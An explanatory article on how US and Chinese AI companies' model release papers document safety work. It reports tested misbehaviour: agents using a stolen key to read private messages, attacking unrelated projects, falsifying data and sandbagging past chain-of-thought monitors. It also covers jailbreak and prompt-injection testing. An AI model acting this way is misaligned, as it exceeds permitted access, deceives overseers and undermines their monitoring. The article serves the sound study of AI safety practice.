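# AI companies' model release papers as evidence of their safety practices in the US and China

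## What model release papers are and why they are used to study company safety

A model release paper is a document that an AI company publishes to describe a new model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. It usually gives the model's scores on standard tests. It often also explains how the company looked for dangers in the model and what it did about the ones it found. Most release papers are titled model cards, system cards or technical reports.

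Researchers who compare AI safety work in the United States and China rely heavily on release papers because the leading developers in both countries publish them and anyone can read them without access to the company. But the companies under study write these papers themselves, so readers have to judge how much each one can show about the safety work behind the model.

### Forms, authors and timing

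A model card was originally a short standard form that gave a model's basic facts and test results. A system card mainly covers a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. The largest US developers usually publish one with a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). A technical report, which Chinese developers usually publish, mainly covers how the developer built the model and how well it performs.

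The title of a release document is a poor guide to its contents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared release documents from four US companies and found that Google DeepMind had split its account of Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a longer report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. In the model card, Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's danger thresholds, but it defines those thresholds in the longer report. Meta put its whole account of Muse Spark into one "Safety & Preparedness Report". Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long. A reader who compared it only with Google's model card would conclude that Google had explained far less than it had.

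The developer's own staff write the paper, though outsiders may contribute. For its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model. It thanked its outside testers by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans to deploy GPT-4. Some papers also include a third-party evaluation, a test that an organisation other than the developer designs and runs. The developer still decides how much of the result to include.

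Companies usually publish a model release paper on the day they release the model. For example, shortly before it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI posted an update on its preparations and promised more detail in the system card "at launch".

### From a two-page form to a defence of the release

The model card was a response to concern about unequal errors. Commercial face-recognition systems had worked badly for some groups of people, and the failures came to light only once the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a team mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The record would have nine sections, including the model's date and version, intended uses, test data and caveats. It would focus on test results for separate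 groups, for instance by age and skin type, and for combinations of groups. The paper included two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. It did not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques".

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of its training data or the training method, citing competition and safety.

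In a footnote to the system card that came with the technical report, OpenAI credited the model card proposal and two 2022 publications: Meta's "system cards", from February, and OpenAI's own account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, from April. People who use a chatbot deal with a system made up of the model and the usage policies, access controls and monitoring around it, and OpenAI often analysed that whole system. It compared an early GPT-4 that had few safeguards with the version it launched. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. This was an early dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI called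 the card "not comprehensive" and described its examples as cherry-picked.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help people judge what a model was suitable for. Samadi argues that system cards now serve as a public justification for deployment: a company reports a test, compares the result with a threshold, names a safeguard and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the company is also defending its own decision to release the model, it has a motive to choose evidence that supports that decision. But when it sets out its reasoning step by step, outsiders can check whether any steps are missing.

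### Neighbouring documents

Release papers are easy to confuse with other AI safety documents that companies and regulators produce. A safety framework, for example, is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A release paper shows how a company applied its policy to a particular model. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach that level and lists the extra controls that followed. Readers of the card may need the framework to know what "Critical" means, but the framework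 alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever acted on it.

In a governance white paper, a company explains how it thinks about managing AI across its business or how it applies government rules. The paper need not mention any particular model. A filing is the set of documents and test results that a provider must give Chinese regulators before it offers a generative AI service to the public.

### Is the release paper the most current source?

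There are three reasons to treat release papers as the latest word on a company's safety practice. First, each paper names a model and carries a date, so readers know which model it describes and when the company published it. Mitchell and colleagues asked for both details largely so that people could tell whether they were looking at the latest version and match known faults to the right one. Second, the company writing the paper knows the most about the model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that managing the risks of frontier AI takes up-to-date and reliable information, and that the organisations building the systems have significant access to it. Third, each new model gives the company an occasion to write again.

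OpenAI's papers from autumn 2026 show how fast that cycle can run. The company published the Astra card on 3 September. It added an appendix on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and another a week later on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site also listed an October update on Sol and Luna, a 29 October addendum on Luna, an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, and separate system cards for a cybersecurity model and an image generator, among others.

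Companies update their safety frameworks less often than they publish release papers, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. The wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023 and the second to October 2024, almost thirteen months later. Two more versions followed within the next seven months.

Researchers who have used release papers give a more modest reason for doing so. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford Martin School policy paper, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries. In the conference version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose release papers for their detailed insight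 into companies' approaches to safety and governance. They value white papers for showing how companies apply rules. They do not call release papers the most current source, and they warn that companies regularly update their documents and that studying documents does not show what companies do in practice.

Model release papers can be out of date. A company can release a model first and publish the paper weeks later, or never, so its most recent paper may describe a model it has already replaced.

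A paper can also go out of date while its model is still on sale. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in its first month. On 9 September it removed a chart that compared models and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set the test up wrongly, so a copy saved on launch day contains the wrong scores. Comparisons with older models can also mislead, since OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions and may differ from those it published when the models were new. When OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, it wrote that system cards describe safety metrics "at launch", while the hub would report them on an ongoing basis. Tom's Guide reproduced the passage in *OpenAI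 just published a new safety report on AI development*.

Companies also publish new policies without waiting for a new model. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a separate policy document setting conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

The most serious limit of a release paper is that it describes a model after training has finished. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published the system card seven months later. Between training and release, a company tests the model and often deploys it internally for its own use, which outsiders learn about afterwards if at all. Companies disclose decisions about models still in training elsewhere, if they disclose them at all. The Yicai journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, mentions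 two such decisions from that autumn: OpenAI disclosed in a post of 18 November that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both decisions bear directly on safety practice, but the models concerned did not yet have release papers.

A release paper is usually the most recent detailed account of what a company did with one named model. A later policy or blog post may be a better source for the company's current rules or its work on its next model, so careful researchers note the date and version of everything they cite.

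### What a reader finds inside

The safety statements in release papers vary widely in how strong they are as evidence. Almost all of them are test results, descriptions of methods, promises or records of decisions. A reader also has to consider what the company left out. An imaginary model called Heron can illustrate each of these.

Suppose the Heron paper contains the sentence "Heron solved 12 of our 80 hacking exercises." If the company is honest, this test result establishes that one version of Heron could do at least that much under the conditions of the test. Heron might still be capable of more, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Samadi notes that OpenAI acknowledged this in the system card for its o1 model, where it described its risk tests as a lower bound and added that the near-final version it had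 tested might perform differently from the one it shipped. Results about good behaviour can also mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. In one of the September additions to the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

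"We gave Heron ten attempts at each exercise, with internet access and no safety filters" describes a method. It helps a reader interpret the score of 12 out of 80 and judge whether another company's score is comparable. For example, OpenAI explains in the Astra card that it tested jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help) on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product. Those scores therefore measure one layer of protection, and the full product should be harder to jailbreak. The description doesn't prove that the company followed the method. Outsiders can check this best with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they can repeat the test themselves.

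A promise such as "We will retest Heron every three months and publish the results" is good evidence of what the company was willing to say in public on that date, but not that a retest took place. Promises are useful because researchers can later check whether the company kept them. OpenAI's promise of safety detail in the Astra card was easy to check, and the company kept it. But *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies have backed away from larger commitments. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. A researcher who had treated those pledges as evidence of practice would have relied on commitments the companies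 could withdraw.

Some sentences in release papers record a decision, such as "Because Heron solved the hardest exercise, we held back its release for three weeks and limited access to approved customers." These sentences come closest to showing safety work, since they connect a finding to something the company then did to its own disadvantage. Samadi recounts a well-known example from Anthropic's card for Claude 4. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it released the model with the stricter protections that the threshold requires. Outsiders can confirm part of such a record, since customers notice when a company restricts access, but outsiders cannot see the options the company rejected or the decisions it chose not to write down.

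Finally, the Heron paper might have no section on biological weapons. That would show only that the company did not publish such a test in that paper. The company may not have run one, or it may have kept the result private or put it in another document. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. No details of its scope or timing were available. If that report is right, it was a mistake to infer from DeepSeek's silence that it had not tested for such risks.

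Companies sometimes explain what they leave out of these papers. OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding GPT-4's technical details, and it states in the Astra card that it dropped two older security tests because recent models score near the top on them. Readers can dispute reasons like these, but an unexplained omission is harder to interpret. It is meaningful evidence mainly when the company's previous paper included the missing section or when a law required it.

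## What US companies' release papers report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is worth reading in full because it covers the tests, the safeguards and the release decision in one document. It is a web page whose main text has ten numbered parts, more than 50 figures and more than 20 tables. Nearly all of it concerns safety, and only the short parts on health advice and factual errors resemble ordinary performance testing.

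The card opens with a seven-point summary, which also appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Four of the points describe ways Astra behaves more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The others are that Astra has reached the Critical level for hacking, that OpenAI now monitors it for misbehaviour when customers use it, and that it is harder to monitor than Sol.

### The Astra card in order

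OpenAI's release paper for Astra covers training in two short paragraphs. The company reports that it filtered "diverse datasets" and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach Astra to reason before it replies. It does not give the model's size, the computing power used to train it or the sources of the data. OpenAI's disclosure on these points has changed little since GPT-4.

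OpenAI gives more detail about its internal deployment of Astra. After earlier models misbehaved severely during very hard hacking exercises, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company tightened its controls on training and testing. When it later concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level, it encrypted saved copies of the model and set up automated monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules, but the card does not give the number of projects affected or the length of the pauses.

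OpenAI built its refusal tests around difficult conversations, modelled on real use, in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. It warns readers not to treat the failure rates as typical of everyday traffic. It also tests whether models refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. Astra did about as well as Sol or better across these tests.

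OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks for the jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, so a good score is less likely to mean that Astra had only learned to recognise the kinds of attack it saw in training.

The card has two sets of results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent. On OpenAI's own test, the model's resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but Gray Swan's suggests much more remaining risk. Its figure is more useful to a customer planning to use Astra as an agent, because attackers can usually try more than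 once.

The alignment tests put the models in situations where breaking a rule would help them finish a task. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the models ran into barriers such as access-denied messages. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

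OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and simulated what each model would have done next. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The card describes several of Astra's cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Examples like this let readers judge whether they would also call the flagged behaviour serious.

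Outside testers found problems that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked unrelated open-source projects, using methods that included writing malicious code and inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. Still, a reader who saw only the zero from OpenAI's planted-target test would have thought the model more trustworthy than it was.

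Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. OpenAI published this result alongside Apollo's caveat that the low rate was not substantial evidence in either direction, since Apollo had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

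The card's least flattering result is about monitoring for misbehaviour, which companies do partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether it would do this unprompted. But the fact that it can makes every low score on a dangerous capability evaluation somewhat less reassuring.

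OpenAI released Astra anyway, reasoning that it respects safety restrictions more often than Sol does. OpenAI also promises not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. The card does not specify the limit, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

The final part applies the company's safety framework. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra got full marks on a benchmark of known flaws in a browser's code. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one.

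OpenAI's trial of Astra on real software was more informative. Experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas or direction, and up to 64 copies could work together with web access. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

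The security firm Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still assigned the Critical level, a cautious reading of the evidence that committed the company to stronger controls.

OpenAI was less open about its threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI describes this as below its threshold for the High level, but the text does not give the threshold, so readers cannot tell how far below it Astra scored.

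### From a virology test to a release decision

The biology results show how a company gets from a threat to a decision to release. OpenAI starts with a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Its stated hypothesis is that the novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that experts rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI also developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them to selected outsiders. It left them out of the card because they could help someone plan an attack. That is a sensible reason, but the public has to trust OpenAI and its reviewers that the scenarios are realistic.

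One test of this skill is a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The card documents this step well, but it is still unclear whether someone who gets good answers from a model could carry them out in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion.

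Elicitation is harder to judge. OpenAI states that it tried several methods across its capability tests, including different prompts and, "where relevant", extra software around the model. It calls the results a lower bound. OpenAI does not specify which methods it used for the virology questions or how many attempts Astra had. It describes the hacking trial far more fully, giving the number of copies, the tools, the reasoning setting and the hours. Another laboratory could attempt a similar hacking trial, but it would have to guess at the set-up of the virology test.

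OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper estimate of how many questions Astra could answer. On the virology questions, Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct.

To set a threshold, OpenAI used SecureBio's results from 36 human virologists, who averaged 22.1%. It chose 31%, roughly the score that an expert needs to beat four-fifths of the others. Astra was far above it on either count. OpenAI used three other tests of laboratory skill at the same level:

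| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Faults in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Faults in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra passes the third test's threshold only after the adjustment for refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores. By that method, Astra would have 38 correct out of 44, or 86%, and would still pass.

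The virology score itself has some outside support. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to Astra before release, with the product's filters off, and SecureBio measured 57.8% on its virology test. That score lies between OpenAI's two figures and was the highest SecureBio had seen.

OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risk because the model exceeded three of the four thresholds. The card does not give a rule for how many tests a model has to pass. Two of the four tests may also have become too easy to distinguish new models from one another, and OpenAI is considering dropping them. The result therefore mainly confirms that Astra needs the kind of protection OpenAI already had in place.

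It is less clear whether Astra has reached Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a new biological threat or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI tested for this with four prediction tasks, three of them new. In one, the model had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses could enter cells using receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI also tested a version without the usual refusals, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The best score on the coronavirus task was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, and Astra also missed the other three thresholds. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

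Tests of this kind can easily go wrong. In an older test that OpenAI has retired, some unfinished versions of the model used the name of a setting to work out that each question had only one right answer. Astra scored zero on the same test, while the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI does not explain the drop. A low score on a new biology task is weak evidence until others have had time to check the task for faults.

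OpenAI then argues that its safeguards are good enough for a High model. Astra refuses dangerous requests, separate programs check the conversation and can block an answer, and staff can restrict or ban accounts. In OpenAI's own test of the model's refusals, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests. SecureBio used a different set of questions and found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse. That was up from 66.2% for Sol, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in six. OpenAI argues that one bad answer matters less than it seems, because an attacker would need help with many steps and would meet more refusals, blocks and bans along the way. This argument is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's initial hypothesis about novices.

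Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The card does not name the companies where it describes this work.

The documentation gives the least detail about the release decision itself. OpenAI wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public card summarizes the internal report but does not include the group's recommendation, any disagreements within the group or an estimate of how much risk remained. Samadi writes that when a card's reasoning breaks off like this, the reader is left with "a summary of institutional judgement". Readers of the Astra card can follow the biology path as far as the safeguards but have to trust the company on the rest.

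### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also puts its tests and its risk judgements in one document. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is 319 pages long. Besides safety, it covers ordinary performance, including a test called Vending-Bench. Like OpenAI, Anthropic revises its cards after publication. Two days after publishing this one, it added a list of corrections, some of them to figures labelled with the wrong model's name.

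Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, from September, explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in these fields to apply for Mythos. The split lets outsiders see part of the release decision. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which any customer could confirm by asking biology questions.

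Anthropic's newest card, from November, differs most from OpenAI's in how it tests for biological risk. Its CB-2 threshold covers whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's account of a trial in which people used Mythos 5.2 for demanding scientific projects. One project concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

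A trial like this is closer to the real threat than a set of questions because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. But it is small, and the result depends on the opinions of participants and graders. OpenAI's question sets are easier to repeat and to compare between models.

Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. OpenAI at least attaches preliminary numbers to its Critical biology tests. Without a number or some other test fixed in advance, a company can find each new model slightly more capable than the last and never have to act. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not met a separate autonomy threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

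Anthropic also includes an assessment of model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests of its own that deserve protection. None of the ten parts of OpenAI's main text is about this.

Google still divides its safety reporting among several documents, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which predates the Gemini 4 models, is meant to give "essential information" on limitations, safeguards and safety performance. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to separate safety reports for full evaluation results and its plans for reducing risk. The danger levels are in a third document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company has revised three times since May 2024. A reader needs all three to follow one result from threat to decision, and has to check that they cover the same model and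 the same version of the framework.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, explains fairly openly how the company chooses which threats to test. Google DeepMind looked for situations in which the model could help someone cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, drawing on published research, past cases, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It calls its estimates of the possible harm "highly uncertain" because there are so few past events to learn from, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise. The report explains more than OpenAI's card about where the scenarios came from, but less about the obstacle facing an attacker.

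Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, was about as long and detailed as a short Google card from the same month, and AI safety experts criticised it, according to Fortune. For Muse Spark, Meta switched to the single, dedicated safety report that Samadi examined.

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and links the scenarios in each group to particular ways a model might behave. OpenAI and Anthropic instead divide much of their testing by field, such as biology or hacking, and test whether the model's ability has reached a set level. Safeguards can improve a model's behaviour without changing its underlying ability, so a good result on one kind of test cannot substitute for a good result on the other. The Grok 4 card dates from August 2025, more than a year before the Astra card, so it is weak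 evidence of xAI's practice in late 2026.

### Late and missing papers in 2025

In spring 2025, two leading US companies released models without a paper. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published a model card, although it had promised at the Seoul summit a year earlier to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had given the same answer a week before.

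The explanation may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could check it. Meanwhile, people were using the model with no public account of its risks. Fortune reported in a second article that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" when Google published it. Google DeepMind later changed the names in the card so that readers could tell the March version of the model from the newer May version.

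OpenAI did not intend to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It told Fortune that the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models were more capable. This is partly reasonable, since a weaker model is less likely to create new severe risks if the company has already tested a stronger one for them. But the company decides which models count as frontier models, and a weaker model can still behave badly in ways the stronger one does not.

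OpenAI now publishes safety papers for many models that are not its most capable. Its deployment safety site lists updates on its smaller GPT-6 models, a card for GPT-Live-1.1, an addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6 and a model card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Google routinely publishes model cards with summaries and separate reports with the full results. Companies have less freedom to skip these papers than in 2025 because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish certain information when they release a new frontier model.

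## What Chinese companies' release papers report

Engineers can learn a great deal from Chinese developers' technical reports, but the reports often have only a short section on safety or none. Two developers went further in December 2026, when DeepSeek published a company-wide policy on severe risks and MiniMax described dangerous abilities it had found in its new model, M4.

### What fills a technical report

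DeepSeek released a preview of its two V4 models, Pro and Flash, on 24 April 2026. The main text of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is about 45 pages. Roughly 18 cover the design of the models and the computing systems behind them, about a dozen cover training, and most of the rest present test results.

DeepSeek is far more open about its engineering than OpenAI is in the Astra card. It reports that Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it lists the settings for successive stages of training. It also says that training repeatedly became unstable, and that it found two fixes that work but does not fully understand why they do.

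DeepSeek's V4 report has no section on safety, and its chapters on training and testing describe no safety tests. DeepSeek tested V4 on general knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. It also had people compare V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks from 13 industries, without knowing which model had produced which answer. The company was therefore willing to run and publish tests that took a lot of human work, but those tests measured the model's usefulness. The report also describes filtering mass-produced and templated web pages out of the training data because they can make a model worse, but does not mention filtering out dangerous material at that stage.

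Some passages bear on safety indirectly. DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro as a coding agent in their daily work, and 52% thought it was ready to be their main coding model. This is evidence of internal deployment, but the survey results don't include how DeepSeek supervised the agents. The report also describes a system that lets agents run programs in sandboxes, or closed-off environments, and records every command and its result. This log would help anyone investigating misbehaviour, though DeepSeek presents it as a way to resume interrupted training, trace changes and reproduce earlier sessions.

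DeepSeek (2026) also published a separate model card for V4, which has no section on risks and reports no safety tests. Its eight pages cover the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. The longest part is about data, where DeepSeek says it tries to remove personal information and strips identifying details from any user conversations it trains on. The Chinese version (DeepSeek, 2026) has the same headings and also leaves out risks and safety tests. The headings closely follow the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have written the card mainly for regulators.

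Other Chinese developers have published some safety results. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, included a short safety section in *Kimi K2* (2025). The company used Promptfoo, an open-source attack tool, to send K2 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to chemical and biological weapons, with and without jailbreaks. It compared K2's pass rates with those of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

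Moonshot's later publications emphasize performance. Moonshot introduces the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) as an account of the model's training methods and evaluation results. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for its next model, the company presents benchmark scores and promises a technical report with more on architecture, training and evaluations. K3 went online on 16 July 2026, before the full report was available, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

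Z.ai's August 2025 report on GLM-4.5 includes results from SafetyBench, a public set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories such as mental health, privacy and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9% overall, and its lowest category score was 77.4%, for unfairness and bias. Z.ai's February 2026 report on GLM-5 presents the model as a step towards AI that can carry out long software projects, and emphasizes lower running costs and a new training system.

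Alibaba's Qwen3 report, from May 2025, has no section on safety. It mentions safety as one of several labels Alibaba gave its training text to help filter it. A few months later, Alibaba published a separate report on Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check whether a prompt or an answer is safe. Someone who read only the main Qwen3 report would have underestimated the company's safety research. According to TechNode, Alibaba was releasing Qwen4 models by December 2026, so these papers are weak evidence of its current practice.

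When these reports include safety tests, the tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or recognises the safe answer. They do not measure dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI's virology test does. A good score on the biological weapons questions used to test K2 would show that K2 usually declines to answer them, but not whether it knows enough to be dangerous.

Chinese companies may also have test results that they report only in filings or keep private. DIGITIMES cites experts who think the authorities' vigilance about AI risks encourages Chinese firms to be discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. If she is right, some of the difference between the two countries' papers comes from what companies gain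 by publishing.

### Open weights in place of a system card

Many Chinese developers let people download their models, which gives outsiders evidence that a system card cannot provide. DeepSeek released V4's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Researchers can test the model without the company's filters and keep an exact copy, so the company cannot change it between tests.

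DeepSeek argues that this openness makes AI safer. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company writes in its December policy that open weights let outsiders inspect a model and verify how it behaves. It adds that they let organisations keep their data under local control and adapt models for their own defence, so that society depends less on any single provider. For example, a hospital's security team could use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company.

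Open weights are still a poor substitute for documentation. The weights do not show which tests DeepSeek ran before the release, what it found or why it went ahead. Outsiders also have to find dangers for themselves that the company could have reported on the day of release. Anyone may download V4-Pro, but few people can run it. Even with most of the model stored at about four bits per parameter, the weights alone need roughly 800 gigabytes of memory. In practice, detailed testing falls to well-funded laboratories and government institutes.

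Those institutes can sometimes test a model without its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and US institutes tested K3's hacking ability before the weight release. Moonshot said it was releasing the weights later so that it could work out technical details with its partners, but a gap like this also lets testers report problems while the developer can still change its plans.

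The main objection to open weights is that people can strip the safeguards from them. Filters around a hosted chatbot run on the company's servers, so they do not come with the download. Refusal training is part of the model, but a user can weaken it by training the model further on examples of harmful answers. DeepSeek acknowledged this danger in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. A company also cannot correct or recall copies that people have already downloaded, as it can with a hosted model.

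Both arguments can be right about the same model. Losing the safeguards could be serious if the model is very good at hacking or weapons work, but it matters little if the model could not help much with an attack anyway, and then the benefits of openness may well be greater. To decide between the arguments, people need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, which most of these technical reports leave out.

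### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

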